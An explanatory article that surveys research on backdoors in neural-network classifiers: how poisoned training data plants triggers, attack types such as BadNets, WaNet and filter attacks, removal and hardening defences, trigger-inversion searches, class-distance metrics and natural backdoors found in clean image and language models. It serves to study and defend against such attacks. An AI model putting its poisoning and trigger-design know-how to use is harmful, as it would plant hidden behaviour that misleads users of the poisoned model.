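# Removing backdoors from neural networks, and what removal does to the separation between classes

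## What a backdoor is, and what removal and hardening each aim at

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input carries a certain pattern or transformation, called the trigger, it returns an answer the attacker picked in advance. Many papers call this a "Trojan". Much of the research on removing backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

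Removal aims to stop the trigger from working in a network where an attacker has planted a backdoor, without losing much accuracy on ordinary pictures. Hardening means training any already trained network further, whether or not it has been attacked, so that a picture must be changed more before the network assigns it to a different class. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DECK*, treat these as separate kinds of defence, although their own method is meant to do both.

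### From a picture to a class

A picture enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. A layer's units are called neurons, and their outputs are called activations. Training adjusts the weights and constants to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels.

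The latent representation, h, is the vector of activations just before the final layer. In ResNet-18, a mid-sized network common in these experiments, h has 512 entries. The final layer has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and it computes the score of class k as w_k · h + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

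The decision boundary between classes j and k is where their scores are equal: (w_k − w_j) · h + (b_k − b_j) = 0. This boundary is flat in the space of latent representations, but it can take almost any shape in the space of pictures because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Editing a picture changes the network's answer only if the edit moves the picture across a boundary. The distance from one class to another is the size of the smallest trigger that moves most pictures of the first class across the boundary into the second.

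### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated this on image classifiers in *BadNets*. In one experiment, they started with 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They made copies of the stop-sign photographs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They then labelled the copies as speed limits and trained a classifier on the originals and copies together.

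The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on ordinary signs would have had little reason to reject it. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

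The average obscures changes in individual classes. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. The poisoning seems to have changed more than the network's response to yellow squares, though one network with three classes is weak evidence.

Ordinary training can produce a backdoor because the attacker's two goals hardly conflict, so a network can learn both. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) expresses these goals as a sum of two losses for each training picture. The first is low when the network gives the clean picture its true label, and the second is low when the network assigns the same picture, with the trigger added, to the target class. The attacker also needs to poison only a small part of the training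 set. Poisoning 10% was enough in the BadNets experiments on handwritten digits, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, cites successful attacks at 0.005%.

In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Many removal methods look for such neurons.

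Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a backdoor geometrically. Suppose classes A, B and C lie along a line. In a clean network, an image of class C must change a lot before the network classifies it as A. Poisoned training adds a new direction, the presence of the trigger, and a short step in that direction moves an image from B or C into A. The smallest change that makes the network classify every image as A is therefore no larger than the trigger. It may be smaller, since a network can learn to respond to only part of the attacker's pattern.

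A trigger differs from an adversarial example, in which an attacker computes a tiny perturbation for one picture. That perturbation generally fails on other pictures, and the attacker does not need to tamper with the network. Wang and colleagues reserve the word "backdoor" for something an attacker injected. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues use it more widely, because small triggers that work on a whole class also turn up in networks nobody attacked. They call these natural backdoors.

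### Which classes flip, and what triggers look like

An all-to-one backdoor makes the network classify triggered pictures from every other class as a single target class. A class-to-class backdoor does this for only one victim class, as with the stop signs. All-to-one backdoors are also called "universal", and class-to-class ones are called "label-specific" or, in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), "partial" and "source-specific". A rarer form is the all-to-all backdoor. In the digit experiments of *BadNets*, for example, the trigger made the network read each digit i as i + 1.

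An all-to-one backdoor creates a shortcut from every other class into one target class, so the target stands out when a defender compares all the classes. A class-to-class backdoor may disturb only one pair of classes, so a defender who searches for a single trigger that works on all pictures can miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes to evade such a search.

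Triggers vary as much as targets do. A static trigger is the same pattern on every input, typically a small patch that overwrites some pixels. A pervasive trigger spreads over the whole image. According to *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), an Instagram filter is harder to deal with than a patch because it alters the entire image and its effect on each image depends on that image. A trigger can also cover the whole image without changing from one input to the next, as a faint overlaid pattern can. *DECK*, by Tao and colleagues, still counts such attacks as pervasive.

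Nine attacks recur in the experiments on removal and hardening:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the picture.
- Blend, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a whole second image, such as Hello Kitty or random noise, faintly into the first.
- TrojanNN designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons of an already trained network, then retrains the network to tie that trigger to the target class.
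- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), overlays a faint wave of stripes on training pictures and leaves their labels correct.
- The input-aware attack, which Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, introduced, generates a different trigger for each picture, and a trigger made for one picture does not work on another.
- *WaNet* (2021) bends the picture with a small, smooth warp that people rarely notice.
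- LIRA learns the trigger while it poisons the network; Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, contrast this with attacks whose trigger a person defines by hand.
- DFST, from *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), uses a generative network to repaint the picture in a style, such as the light of a sunset.
- Instagram-filter attacks recolour the photograph; *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists five usual filters, among them the black-and-white Gotham and the pastel Nashville.

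### What the defender has to work with

The defender usually has the network's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures, called the reference data. Iwahana and colleagues follow a common convention and make this set 5% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 pictures. The defender has no example of the trigger, does not know the target class, and is often unsure whether the network has a backdoor.

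This position reflects how organisations obtain models. They download them, buy them or pay someone else to train them, and as Reese and colleagues point out, they often cannot inspect the original data. Wang and colleagues note that a user may be unable to discard a suspect model, either because they have no data to train a replacement or because they need that specific model as the starting point for another task. Some defences assume access to the complete poisoned training set, so their results are not directly comparable with those of defences that have only 5% of the clean data.

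### Scoring a removal

Researchers judge a removal by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that it assigns to the target class. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) excludes pictures that already belong to the target class from the second number, since those would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing. Researchers can compute the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a real defender can't compute it without the trigger, which they don't have.

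Zhu and colleagues also combined the two numbers into one, which later papers call the defence efficacy rate:

(max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

The falls in attack success and accuracy are both fractions between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if a defence cuts attack success from 100% to zero without reducing accuracy, and 0 if accuracy falls from 100% to zero while the attack works as before. Iwahana and colleagues print the formula with the two terms swapped and a bracket misplaced, which would give negative scores, but their reported results match the form above.

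In one of those results, fine-pruning, which cuts neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures and then retrains the rest, failed to weaken a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. Attack success stayed at 100% and accuracy fell from 93.81% to 93.68%, so the score is (0 − 0.0013 + 1) / 2, or 49.94%. A defence that removes nothing and barely changes accuracy therefore scores about 50%, and the range that separates good methods from useless ones runs from 50% to 100%.

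The table shows that case alongside three others on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM is the retraining method that Zhu and colleagues propose, and ABL trains a new network on the poisoned data.

| Defence and attack | Source | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, BadNets all-to-one | Iwahana and colleagues | 93.81 → 93.68 | 100 → 100 | 49.94 |
| Neural Cleanse, BadNets all-to-one | Zhu and colleagues | 91.82 → 57.22 | 93.79 → 0.90 | 79.14 |
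| FT-SAM, BadNets all-to-all | Zhu and colleagues | 91.89 → 91.87 | 74.42 → 1.03 | 86.69 |
| ABL, BadNets all-to-all | Zhu and colleagues | 91.89 → 44.39 | 74.42 → 40.65 | 43.14 |

Neural Cleanse scores 79 in a run where the network lost more than a third of its accuracy, because the formula gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. Few users would accept that exchange. FT-SAM's 86.69 is almost the best possible score, because the all-to-all attack worked on just 74.42% of pictures before the defence, so even a perfect defence could not score above 87.21. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the same kind of attack started at 27.81%, which lowers the maximum score to about 64. Averages over several attacks combine scores with different maximums, so it is worth looking at the raw accuracy and attack success rate as well.

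The formula does not include the distances between classes, so a defence can score close to 100 by closing the one shortcut that the attacker opened, whether the other distances grew, shrank or stayed the same. Hardening aims to increase these distances. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao and colleagues try to enlarge the distance in both directions for every pair of classes, so that an attacker would need a pattern large enough to contain recognisable features of the target class. A network could pass the removal test and still have pairs of classes where a small patch is enough to change the prediction from one to the other. It is an open question how often a method that removes the trigger also increases the separation between classes at all.

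## How to measure the distance between two classes

A defender who wants to know whether a repair has moved two classes apart needs a number for how far apart they are. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao and colleagues use the size of the smallest trigger that flips one class to the other, and they define the distance from class a to class b as

D(a→b) = min over T of E‖T(x) − x‖

Here T is a single edit, such as adding a patch, that makes the network assign pictures of class a to class b. The size of the change to a picture x is ‖T(x) − x‖, and E is the average over pictures of class a. To apply the definition, researchers must choose which edits to search through and how to measure the size of a change, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

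### One edit for a whole class

The distance between two classes depends on which one you start from. On an ordinary ResNet-20, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues measured a distance of 45 from plane to car and 67 from car to plane. This could happen if planes lie closer than cars to the boundary between the two classes, because a smaller edit would then move them across it. Some classes are hard to leave whichever class is the target. In the same network, the average distance out of a class ranged from 45 for planes to 78 for cars, while the average distance into a class varied less, from 50 for birds to 69 for ships.

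Older measures of separation use the margin, which is the distance from a single picture to the nearest decision boundary. Suppose ten pictures of class a lie 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units from a flat boundary. Their average margin is 5.5 and the smallest is 1, but a single shift that moves nine of them across has to be 9 units long. In a real network, the difference between the margins and the length of the shared shift can be much larger, because each picture has its own shortest direction to the boundary and one shift can't match them all.

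A network can have large class distances and tiny margins. MOTH, the hardening method of *Model Orthogonalization*, trains a network on small triggers between pairs of classes, and it roughly doubled the average distance in the ResNet-20. But adversarial examples perturb each picture separately, and in *DECK*, Tao and colleagues report that the network classified 0% of them correctly both before and after MOTH. Class distance measures resistance to a single edit that works on a whole class, not to edits made for individual pictures.

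### Searching for the smallest trigger

Nobody can try every possible edit, so researchers search for a small one by optimisation. This is trigger inversion, and most versions of it build on the one that Wang and colleagues designed for Neural Cleanse. They describe a trigger by two arrays. The pattern d holds the colours to paint, and the mask m holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to paint them at each position. The stamped picture is

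x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

The mask value m sets how much of the pattern replaces the original pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a pixel has brightness 200 and the pattern has 50, a mask value of 0.1 gives 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. The patch attacks that Wang and colleagues studied use only 0 and 1, but the search has to allow fractions so that it can change the mask in small steps.

The search minimises a loss with two parts:

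loss(network's answer on x′, target class b) + λ · (sum of the values in m)

The first part is low when the network assigns the stamped pictures to class b. The second part is a penalty on the mask's size, and λ sets its weight. Increasing λ steers the search towards smaller triggers but makes it harder to find one that works.

The program starts from a random mask and pattern. At each step it stamps the trigger on some pictures, runs the network and computes the loss. It adjusts m and d slightly to reduce the loss, without changing the network's weights. Whenever a trigger flips enough pictures with a smaller mask than any earlier one, the program stores it. Wang and colleagues also adjust λ during the run to keep the success rate above 99%.

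The choice of pictures determines what kind of trigger the search finds. Measuring class distance requires a search for a class-to-class trigger. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) explains that this search uses only pictures of the victim class, while a search for an all-to-one trigger uses pictures from every class except the target.

The sum of the mask is a proxy for the change to the picture that the definition refers to. Stamping changes a picture by m · (d − x), which depends on the picture, so a black patch on a black background changes nothing. The mask's sum is the same for every picture, so each trigger has a single size.

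### From a trigger to a distance

To measure the distance from a to b, Tao and colleagues draw 100 random pictures of class a from a validation set not used in training. They run the Neural Cleanse search for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the pictures, and require a trigger that flips 90% of them to b. Because each search starts from random values, they run it three times and take the smallest result as the distance. Their published code prints the distances as a matrix, with a row for each victim class and a column for each target class.

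The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of classes. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs. GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, has 43 classes, which make 1,806 pairs, or 5,418 searches at three per pair. For the larger networks from the TrojAI programme, Tao and colleagues measured 100 randomly chosen pairs per network in *Model Orthogonalization* and 20 in *DECK*.

Trigger sizes from the two papers are not directly comparable because they count mask values differently. Wang and colleagues use one mask value per pixel for all three colours, so a 4-by-4 patch has size 16. The other paper adds up the mask values for red, green and blue, so its sizes must be divided by three to give an approximate number of pixels. In one of its examples, a network that nobody had attacked, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, took pictures of turtles for birds once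 they carried a trigger of size 615. That is about 205 pixels, or roughly a 14-by-14 square, which covers 0.4% of a 224-by-224 picture. By the same conversion, an average distance of 57 on CIFAR-10 would be about 19 of a picture's 1,024 pixels.

Even the figure of 205 is the equivalent of that many fully replaced pixels, and the search may spread the change faintly over many more. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, ran the Neural Cleanse search ten times for a trigger that makes a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 classify planes as dogs. Many of the mask values were below 0.1, which keeps at least 90% of the original pixel value. One trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly.

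Tao and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the choice of pictures by repeating the measurement on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 different sets of 100 pictures. The average distance was 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56. For individual pairs of classes, the standard deviation ranged from about 2 to about 7.

With 200 pictures in each set, the average rose to 61.31 and the standard deviation hardly changed, at 4.50. The average also rose, from 69.25 to 73.43, for a network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A likely reason is that a trigger fitted to a small set can exploit quirks of those pictures, and this is harder with a larger set. Papers that use different numbers of pictures will therefore get different distances for the same network.

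Tao and colleagues call the measure "quite stable". A spread of 8% is much smaller than the doubling that hardening can achieve, but larger than a change of a few percent. In their main results, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 starts from an average distance of 53.49, about 4 below the average in the stability test.

### A second measure, for triggers that cover the picture

The mask's size is a poor measure of pervasive triggers. A colour filter alters nearly every pixel, so the count of changed pixels is close to the maximum however subtle the filter is. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) argues that methods that limit a trigger's size only in the image itself assume a static pattern and miss backdoors that respond to a change of style.

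In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues compare the pictures after a separate network has processed them. This network, called the encoder, comes from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and it stays the same whichever network they are testing. They pass the original picture and the triggered picture through it, and take the activations, or features, of an early layer. If the original gives a₁ to a_N and the triggered picture gives â₁ to â_N, the size of the change is the mean squared difference:

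(1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

If four features change by 0, 2, 4 and 0, the mean squared change is (0 + 4 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 5. A pervasive trigger alters each picture differently, so this number varies, and the class distance is its average over the pictures.

The search also needs a different description of a trigger, because a single mask and pattern can't reproduce a filter. In DECK, an encoder turns the picture into features, an adjustable layer alters them, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. The layer treats different regions of the picture differently. A uniform adjustment failed to reproduce one of the usual Instagram filters, for instance, which puts dark orange in the middle and a lighter colour around it.

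The program tunes the layer until the network under test assigns the resulting pictures to class b. Penalties keep each picture close to its original in features, visual structure, smoothness and colour statistics. The reported distance includes only the difference in features, so it isn't exactly the quantity that the search minimises. The protocol again uses 100 pictures, a 90% success rate and the smallest distance from three runs, but each run lasts 300 epochs.

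Which hardening method has the larger effect depends on which of the two measures is used. Tao and colleagues applied both measures to the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 before and after hardening it with MOTH or with DECK, which trains on pervasive triggers.

| Network | Average pixel distance | Average feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 53.49 | 22.62 |
| After MOTH | 109.70 | 25.92 |
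| After DECK | 64.29 | 34.60 |

MOTH raises the average pixel distance by 105% and the average feature distance by 15%. DECK raises the pixel distance by 20% and the feature distance by 53%. Each method most increases the distance that matches the triggers it trains on. Tao and colleagues compare this with adversarial examples, where a network that resists one kind of perturbation may still fail against another.

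On a ResNet-32 trained on SVHN, MOTH nearly tripled the average pixel distance, from 55.11 to 160.65, but reduced the average feature distance from 36.40 to 27.48. The network would be harder to fool with a patch than before, but might be easier to fool with a filter. A claim that a method "increases class distance" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of trigger.

Tao and colleagues checked the feature measure by also searching for ordinary filter triggers. For the SVHN network hardened with DECK, the two searches gave similar improvements, 142.73% and 148.35%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the improvement was 52.66% with DECK's own triggers and 20.42% with filters. The filter search also found a gain in both networks, but the size of the gain depends on the trigger used to measure it.

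### Turning a matrix into one score

Both hardening papers summarise the matrix with the average relative change. For n classes, with D(i→j) the distance before hardening and D̂(i→j) the distance after it, the score is

(1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ over i ≠ j of (D̂(i→j) − D(i→j)) / D(i→j)

The score can differ sharply from the change in the average distance. Suppose a network has just two distances, 10 and 100, and training changes them to 20 and 90. The average distance stays at 55, but the score is +45%, the average of the relative changes +100% and −10%.

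One reason to prefer the relative score is that close pairs are the easiest to attack, so doubling a distance of 10 may matter more than losing 10 from a distance of 100. But the score can rise even when the closest pair gets closer. If one distance falls from 10 to 5 and another rises from 100 to 200, the changes are −50% and +100%, and the score is +25%, even though the smallest trigger an attacker needs has halved in size.

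The score also has a slight upward bias. Doubling a pair's distance adds 100 percentage points, but halving it subtracts only 50, so random measurement errors don't cancel out. With errors of about 8%, as in the CIFAR-10 test, the bias should be below one percentage point, but it would be larger with noisier measurements.

Published results also include positive scores where the average distance fell. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues tested several methods on ten networks from the TrojAI programme. Neural attention distillation, which trains the network to imitate the internal features of a lightly retrained copy, lowered the average feature distance from 4.01 to 3.84 but scored +7.45%. A method that prunes neurons lowered the average further, to 3.68, and scored +3.66%. In one of the ten networks, a ResNet-34, pruning cut the average by 23%, from 4.37 to 3.38, and still scored +6.92%. A reader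 who saw only the scores would conclude that both methods had pushed the classes apart.

The average can also rise while the score is negative. When Tao and colleagues measured distances with filters on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, distillation raised the average from 39.04 to 39.55, but its score was −6.63%. With changes this small, we can't tell from either number whether the classes have moved apart, and the distances for individual pairs are more informative.

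### The closest pair and the triggers a search misses

An average over pairs doesn't show which pair an attacker would choose. In the ResNet-20 with an average distance of 57.48, the distance from cat to dog was 32 and the distance from car to deer was 92. An attacker who is free to choose both classes needs a trigger of size 32, a little over half the average. One who needs cars to be misread needs a trigger of at least 57, which turns them into trucks. One who wants pictures misread as planes can start from ships, with a trigger of size 33. For a user worried about a specific mistake, the relevant distance is that pair's entry in the matrix, while a general claim of security should rest on the smallest entry.

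Each entry is also only an upper bound on the true distance, because the search can miss smaller triggers. If it finds a working trigger of size 57, the smallest working trigger could be that size or much smaller.

Researchers can partly check the search on networks with a planted backdoor. They know the planted trigger works, so a good search should return one no larger. Wang and colleagues ran their search on six such networks, and each time it found a trigger smaller than the planted one. On handwritten digits it returned a mask of size 12.00 for a planted trigger of 16, and on one set of faces it returned 171.11 for 576. For one of two networks with a TrojanNN backdoor, it returned 311.24 for 3,481. These results show that the search can find small triggers when a backdoor provides them, but not that it finds the smallest or works as well between two classes with no planted shortcut.

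Direct evidence shows that the search misses smaller triggers. Tao and colleagues, in their paper on better trigger inversion, trace the problem to the product m · d in the stamping formula. The search has to adjust two arrays that depend on each other, so it can settle on a solution that no small step improves, even though a better one exists.

The alternative method replaces the mask with two variables per pixel, one for brightening it and one for darkening it. It passes both through a curve that is flat at each end, so most pixels settle at no change. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes this as a way to approximate the number of changed pixels. For the plane-to-dog pair, the method found a 39-pixel trigger that worked on 83% of test pictures, while the Neural Cleanse trigger changed 725 pixels and worked on 66%.

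The comparison of 39 with 725 favours the new method, because Neural Cleanse minimises the total strength of the mask, not the number of pixels it changes. For a fairer comparison, Tao and colleagues removed the faintest changes from the Neural Cleanse triggers until both kinds of trigger covered the same number of pixels. This lowered the success rates of the Neural Cleanse triggers by 26% on average. On ImageNet, for a trigger that turns sea turtles into kangaroos, the new method reached 70% success with 822 pixels. The Neural Cleanse trigger reached 28% with about 27,000 pixels, and 22% after trimming to 822.

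The measured distance can also be too small, as these success rates show. The searches are set to reach 90% on the pictures they use, but the resulting triggers can do much worse on new ones. The upper bound therefore holds for the sample, but flipping 90% of the whole class might require a larger trigger. This error does not necessarily cancel the one from missed triggers.

Upper bounds are especially problematic for judging hardening, because the measured distance will rise if hardening makes the search harder, even if the boundary hasn't moved. Reese and colleagues note in the TrojAI final report that trigger inversion often needs careful tuning before it converges on a meaningful pattern. MOTH trains on triggers from a Neural Cleanse-style search and is then evaluated with Neural Cleanse, so the increase in distance it reports may reflect a harder search.

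To check whether MOTH had merely made Neural Cleanse miss small triggers, Tao and colleagues also measured distance with ABS, a search method that either replaces a pixel completely or leaves it alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, the starting distance was 166.12 with ABS and 60.67 with Neural Cleanse, so the absolute values depend heavily on the tool. After MOTH, the score was +289.68% with ABS and +107.60% with Neural Cleanse. Because both scores are positive, it is less likely that MOTH had only made one search miss triggers. But this test covered only one network, and an attacker could still use a small trigger that both searches miss.

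## Telling a planted backdoor from classes that are naturally close

A very small distance from one class to another can be a sign of a planted backdoor, but such distances also occur in clean networks. In the clean ImageNet network where a trigger of size 615 turns turtles into birds, Tao and colleagues needed a trigger of size 1,058 to turn dogs into cats, so by this measure turtles are closer to birds than dogs are to cats. The triggers they recovered from three ImageNet networks with planted backdoors had sizes between about 700 and 880. A defender who treated the smallest trigger as proof of a backdoor would therefore wrongly flag the clean network.

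Tao and colleagues suggest two causes. Some classes look alike. In other cases, the network has come to rely on a low-level feature of the target class that a person would never use to recognise it. Turtles and birds seem to be an example of this second cause. The same reliance appears with pervasive triggers. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues found a change of colour tone that made a clean ImageNet network classify 96% of fish as birds. The altered pictures had tones similar to those of the bird photographs. Filters that attackers had planted in two other networks mostly changed the pictures by a similar amount or more.

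### How common natural backdoors are

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, researchers at Purdue and Rutgers searched 56 clean, downloaded networks for natural triggers of the same forms as 20 kinds of planted backdoor. The networks were 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code. The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network.

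A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. Ideally, a person should still be able to recognise the picture, but no formula measures this, so the researchers limited the size of the change. They sorted the image backdoors into four classes according to how that size was measured. The table gives the success rate of the best all-to-one trigger they found in each network, averaged over 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

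| What the search limits | Average success of natural triggers (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Patch 88, dynamic 84, input-aware 58, composite 100 |
| Overall size of the pixel changes | Invisible 96, WaNet 32 |
| Largest change to any pixel | Blend 86, reflection 80, SIG 69 |
| Change in features | DFST 90, filter 68 |

A dynamic trigger is a patch whose position and pattern depend on the picture, and a composite trigger replaces half the picture with part of another. An invisible trigger hides a string of text in faint noise, and a reflection trigger imitates a reflection in glass. The researchers concluded that WaNet, which warps the picture, has no natural counterpart, probably because such warps do not occur in real photographs.

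Some of these triggers are very small. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a clean VGG16, a common image classifier, assign 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to a single class. The researchers compared it with a planted patch that covered 4.6%. In a clean language model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

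The new search found 315 natural backdoors, far more than three existing scanners did: Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the method with two variables per pixel found 65. These scanners look for patches, and all the backdoors they found were patches, so much of the gap comes from the wider range of triggers in the new search. The total of 315 also includes composite triggers, but a network is hardly faulty if it changes its answer when half the picture shows something else.

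### Why clean networks have them

The researchers think the training data is the main cause. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked on more than 70% of pictures. All the networks were trained on the same pictures, so they had probably learned the same shortcuts.

The architecture and the training settings mattered less. Triggers often worked better on networks from the family they were built on than on other networks. When the researchers retrained a ResNet-18 with smaller batches, the success rate fell by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on about half of the pictures or more.

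This is good evidence that networks share natural backdoors, but weaker evidence that the data causes them, because the experiment never changed the dataset. The class-to-class triggers also made the networks classify dogs as cats, which already look alike.

Reese and colleagues give an example of how data could create an exploitable shortcut. Suppose a network learns to classify aerial photographs, and most of the schools in its training data have a football pitch. It may then classify a military base with a pitch as a school, and an adversary could add a pitch to a base for that purpose. Nobody has tampered with the network or its training data.

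### Why most defences leave them in place

Many defences look for signs that someone has added something abnormal to a network. STRIP, for example, overlays clean pictures on a suspect picture and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same, which tends to happen when a planted trigger is present. Against natural all-to-one patches, it let through at least 20% of the triggered pictures on 17 of 20 ImageNet networks. Fine-pruning made almost no difference to natural patches on CIFAR-10. That test was stricter than the usual one for removal, because the researchers searched for new triggers after pruning.

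Retraining on generated triggers worked better, but mainly against triggers similar to those used in training. On one CIFAR-10 network, training on patches cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27%, but that of DFST-style triggers only from 90% to 73%. Training on feature changes cut the rate for DFST-style triggers to 36%, but left the rate for patches at 82%. Composite triggers still worked every time after either kind of training. Training on patches lowered the network's accuracy by two percentage points.

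Adversarial training reduced accuracy more. On ImageNet, natural patches became larger than the planted ones only at the strongest setting tested, where accuracy was 56%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network.

### The hyperplane account

*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation meant to cover both planted and natural backdoors. Stamping a patch on a picture sets some pixels to fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. If a picture has three pixels, (x, y, z), and the trigger sets the third to 5, every stamped picture has the form (x, y, 5) and lies on the plane z = 5. If the backdoor always works, the network must assign that whole plane to the target class.

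For a picture of any size, the region is the set of pictures x that satisfy

A · x = A · t

Here t holds the trigger's pixel values, and A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each pixel the trigger covers and a 0 for every other pixel. Wang and colleagues call this region a hyperplane. Strictly, a hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the full space, but a patch that fixes k pixels gives a flat region with k fewer.

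Their theorem states that exactly one such region exists if the trigger works on every input and the network has no other trigger. Real networks rarely meet both conditions, and the survey of downloaded networks suggests that they usually have other triggers. The formula also doesn't describe warps or colour filters, which don't set pixels to fixed values.

Wang and colleagues trace the flat region to the activation function. The most common one, ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron whose input is always positive acts as a linear function. They trained a ResNet-18 so that they knew which neurons carried the backdoor. The inputs to those neurons were positive when the trigger was present. They did not see this pattern for pictures without the trigger, or in a clean network.

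NONE, the training method they built on this idea, looks for neurons whose inputs are positive for at least 95% of the training pictures. It discards pictures that produce unusual activations in those neurons, resets the neurons to new starting values and continues training. The defender must control the training, so NONE can't help someone who has downloaded a network that is already trained.

NONE reduced the average attack success of planted backdoors from 93% to 2%. It reduced that of natural backdoors in four networks only from 71% to 41%, and accuracy fell by about four percentage points, with a loss of nine points in one network. If near-linear neurons explained both kinds equally well, we would expect the results to be closer. NONE also failed against large planted patches. A 20-by-20 patch on a 32-by-32 picture still worked 99.8% of the time.

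### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

In practice, natural backdoors cause scanners to flag clean networks as poisoned. The TrojAI programme gave researchers a way to count these errors. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 as a series of competition rounds. Its test teams trained clean and poisoned networks, and the competing teams submitted scanners that estimated each network's probability of being poisoned.

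According to Tao and colleagues, natural triggers caused many false alarms in round 2, so the organisers used adversarial training from round 3 onwards. In round 4, the top scanner still flagged 32 clean networks. Tao and colleagues hardened those 32 with MOTH, their method for enlarging pixel distances, after which the scanner flagged six. The hardening lowered the networks' accuracy by an average of 0.13%. Tao and colleagues report that DECK, which enlarges feature distances, eliminated all of the top scanner's false alarms.

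The researchers applied the MOTH hardening only to the clean networks, so the scanner still caught every poisoned network it had caught before. A user who doesn't know whether a network is clean can't copy this procedure, and hardening a poisoned network could remove the backdoor before the scan. The experiment is better evidence of what would happen if publishers hardened clean networks before releasing them.

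The six remaining cases involved classes that look very similar. In model 905, two road signs differ only by an arrow in the centre, and the scanner's trigger was a few black dots at that spot. Hardening raised the distance between the signs from 1,842 to 3,964, and the larger figure is equivalent to about 36 by 36 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. Tao and colleagues compare this with a planted trigger of size 4,215. The planted triggers in their sample of poisoned round-4 networks ranged from 903 to 6,021, so no cut-off on size could separate this pair from all the planted backdoors. Further hardening is unlikely to help much, because a small edit can make one sign look like the other.

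Reese and colleagues took each team's best scanner and looked for clean networks that at most half of these scanners classified correctly. Such networks made up between 4% and 14% of the clean networks in most rounds, but only two of 72 in round 2. The round 2 result seems at odds with the many false alarms that Tao and colleagues describe. Both can be true if different scanners wrongly flagged different networks, or if the teams' best scanners avoided most of the errors.

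In round 4, the clean networks that most teams misjudged tended to have had the strongest adversarial training, which was meant to suppress natural triggers. This is only a correlation, and it did not appear in every round. The teams also correctly classified many other clean networks with equally strong adversarial training.

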